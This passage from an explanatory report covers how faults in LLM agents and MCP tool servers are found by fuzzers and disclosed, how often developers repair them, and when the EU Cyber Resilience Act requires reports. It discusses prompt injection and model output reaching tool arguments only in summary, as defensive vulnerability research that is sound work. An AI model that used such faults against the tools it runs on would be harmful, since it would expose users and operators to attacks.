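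Developers often pass the responsibility to someone else. When someone reported that users could run Python code through Langflow, a tool for building agents, one of its developers replied that even a sandbox would not keep attackers out and that administrators must not let clients run code. MCP leaves a similar gap because, according to *VIPER-MCP*, the protocol standardises the format of a tool call but does not enforce limits on what the call may do. The paper suggests that MCP frameworks could check all arguments in one place and restrict which dangerous operations each tool may reach. These checks would protect users of badly written servers, but a general framework still couldn't check who owns a particular order.

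Some proposals from 2025 are meant to make responsibility clearer. Shen and colleagues want governments and industry groups to write security standards for common uses of agents, because what counts as a fault in one application may be a feature in another. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a way to send one report to every company the flaw may affect. Sharing reports this way would suit prompt injection well, since a message that works on one application may work on others that use the same model.

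### What happens to reported faults

Several studies report the results of their disclosures. The table includes the fuzzers already described and AgentDoS, a directed grey-box fuzzer from *Autonomy Comes with Costs* for finding resource exhaustion in agents.

| Tool | Findings | Outcome at publication |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 34 faults | 23 CVE numbers |
| VIPER-MCP | 106 faults | 67 CVE numbers |
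| AgentDoS | 36 faults in 16 agents | 15 CVE numbers |
| TaintP2X | 101 paths from model output to a sink | 40 reports sent, 7 faults confirmed, 5 repaired |

The AgentFuzz paper reports 23 CVE numbers in its abstract and results table, but 27 in one passage. The share of faults with CVE numbers ranges from 42 to 68 per cent across the three fuzzers. This is a poor basis for ranking them because a recently reported fault may not have a number yet. A CVE number also does not prove that anyone has repaired the fault.

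TaintP2X analyses source code without running it, so its findings need more checking. In one evaluation, the researchers judged 36 of 114 flagged cases to be false alarms. They sent developers only high-confidence findings, leaving out faults that existing warnings already covered, faults with little impact, and faults in test or demonstration code. Developers had confirmed 7 of the 40 reports. Including a message that triggers the fault would probably persuade more developers, but no study has tested this by sending the same findings with and without one.

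Shen and colleagues tracked how developers responded to all 221 faults in their collection. Developers repaired or partly repaired 133 within 60 days, a cutoff the researchers chose, and 26 later. They acknowledged another 10 without acting on them, and ignored or disputed the remaining 52. The median repair time was 11 days, but a quarter of the repairs took 50 days or more, and the slowest took 209.

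Only 104 of the 159 repairs removed the fault completely, and 43 left it exploitable. In over half of those 43, model output went straight into a tool's arguments, where a strict filter would often have removed something users wanted.

These results come from 50 of the most popular agent projects, so a small MCP server with one volunteer maintainer may well do worse. If the shop reports a fault in the email server two weeks before the shop's own release, it shouldn't count on an update in time, but it can prepare to switch the tool off or put its own check in front of it. The shop also can't rely on CVE notices alone, since some repairs never get one.

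### Which faults must the shop report by law?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include many kinds of software and connected devices. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. But since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that this duty also covers products already on the market and that national market surveillance authorities enforce it.

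Manufacturers send the reports to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that this platform is now operating. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of it. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*).

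A fault that testers find before release appears to fall outside this duty. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026), a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone exploited it without the system owner's permission. Without such evidence, a fault doesn't require a report just because it was previously unknown. The shop's testers have permission, and an unreleased product is not yet on the market. This is an inference from the definitions, not an official ruling on pre-release testing.

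The answer can change if an earlier version of the product is already in use. When testers find a fault, they should check whether the released version has it too, and search that version's logs for signs of an attack. The 24 hours begin once the manufacturer is reasonably certain that an attack has occurred. The manufacturer may make an initial assessment first, but must do so promptly.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act might not cover the support assistant even after release. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) notes that remote software that users only access, such as many websites, is not necessarily a product under the Act. If the shop also offers a mobile app that needs the assistant for one of its functions, the assistant may count as part of the app. An email server sold for customers to install is more clearly covered. The shop should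 get legal advice before release, because the 24-hour reporting deadline leaves little time to settle the question after an attack.

Data protection law may also require a report when a real customer's address leaks, but the leak of order 4418 in the test environment doesn't need one because Boris is an invented customer.
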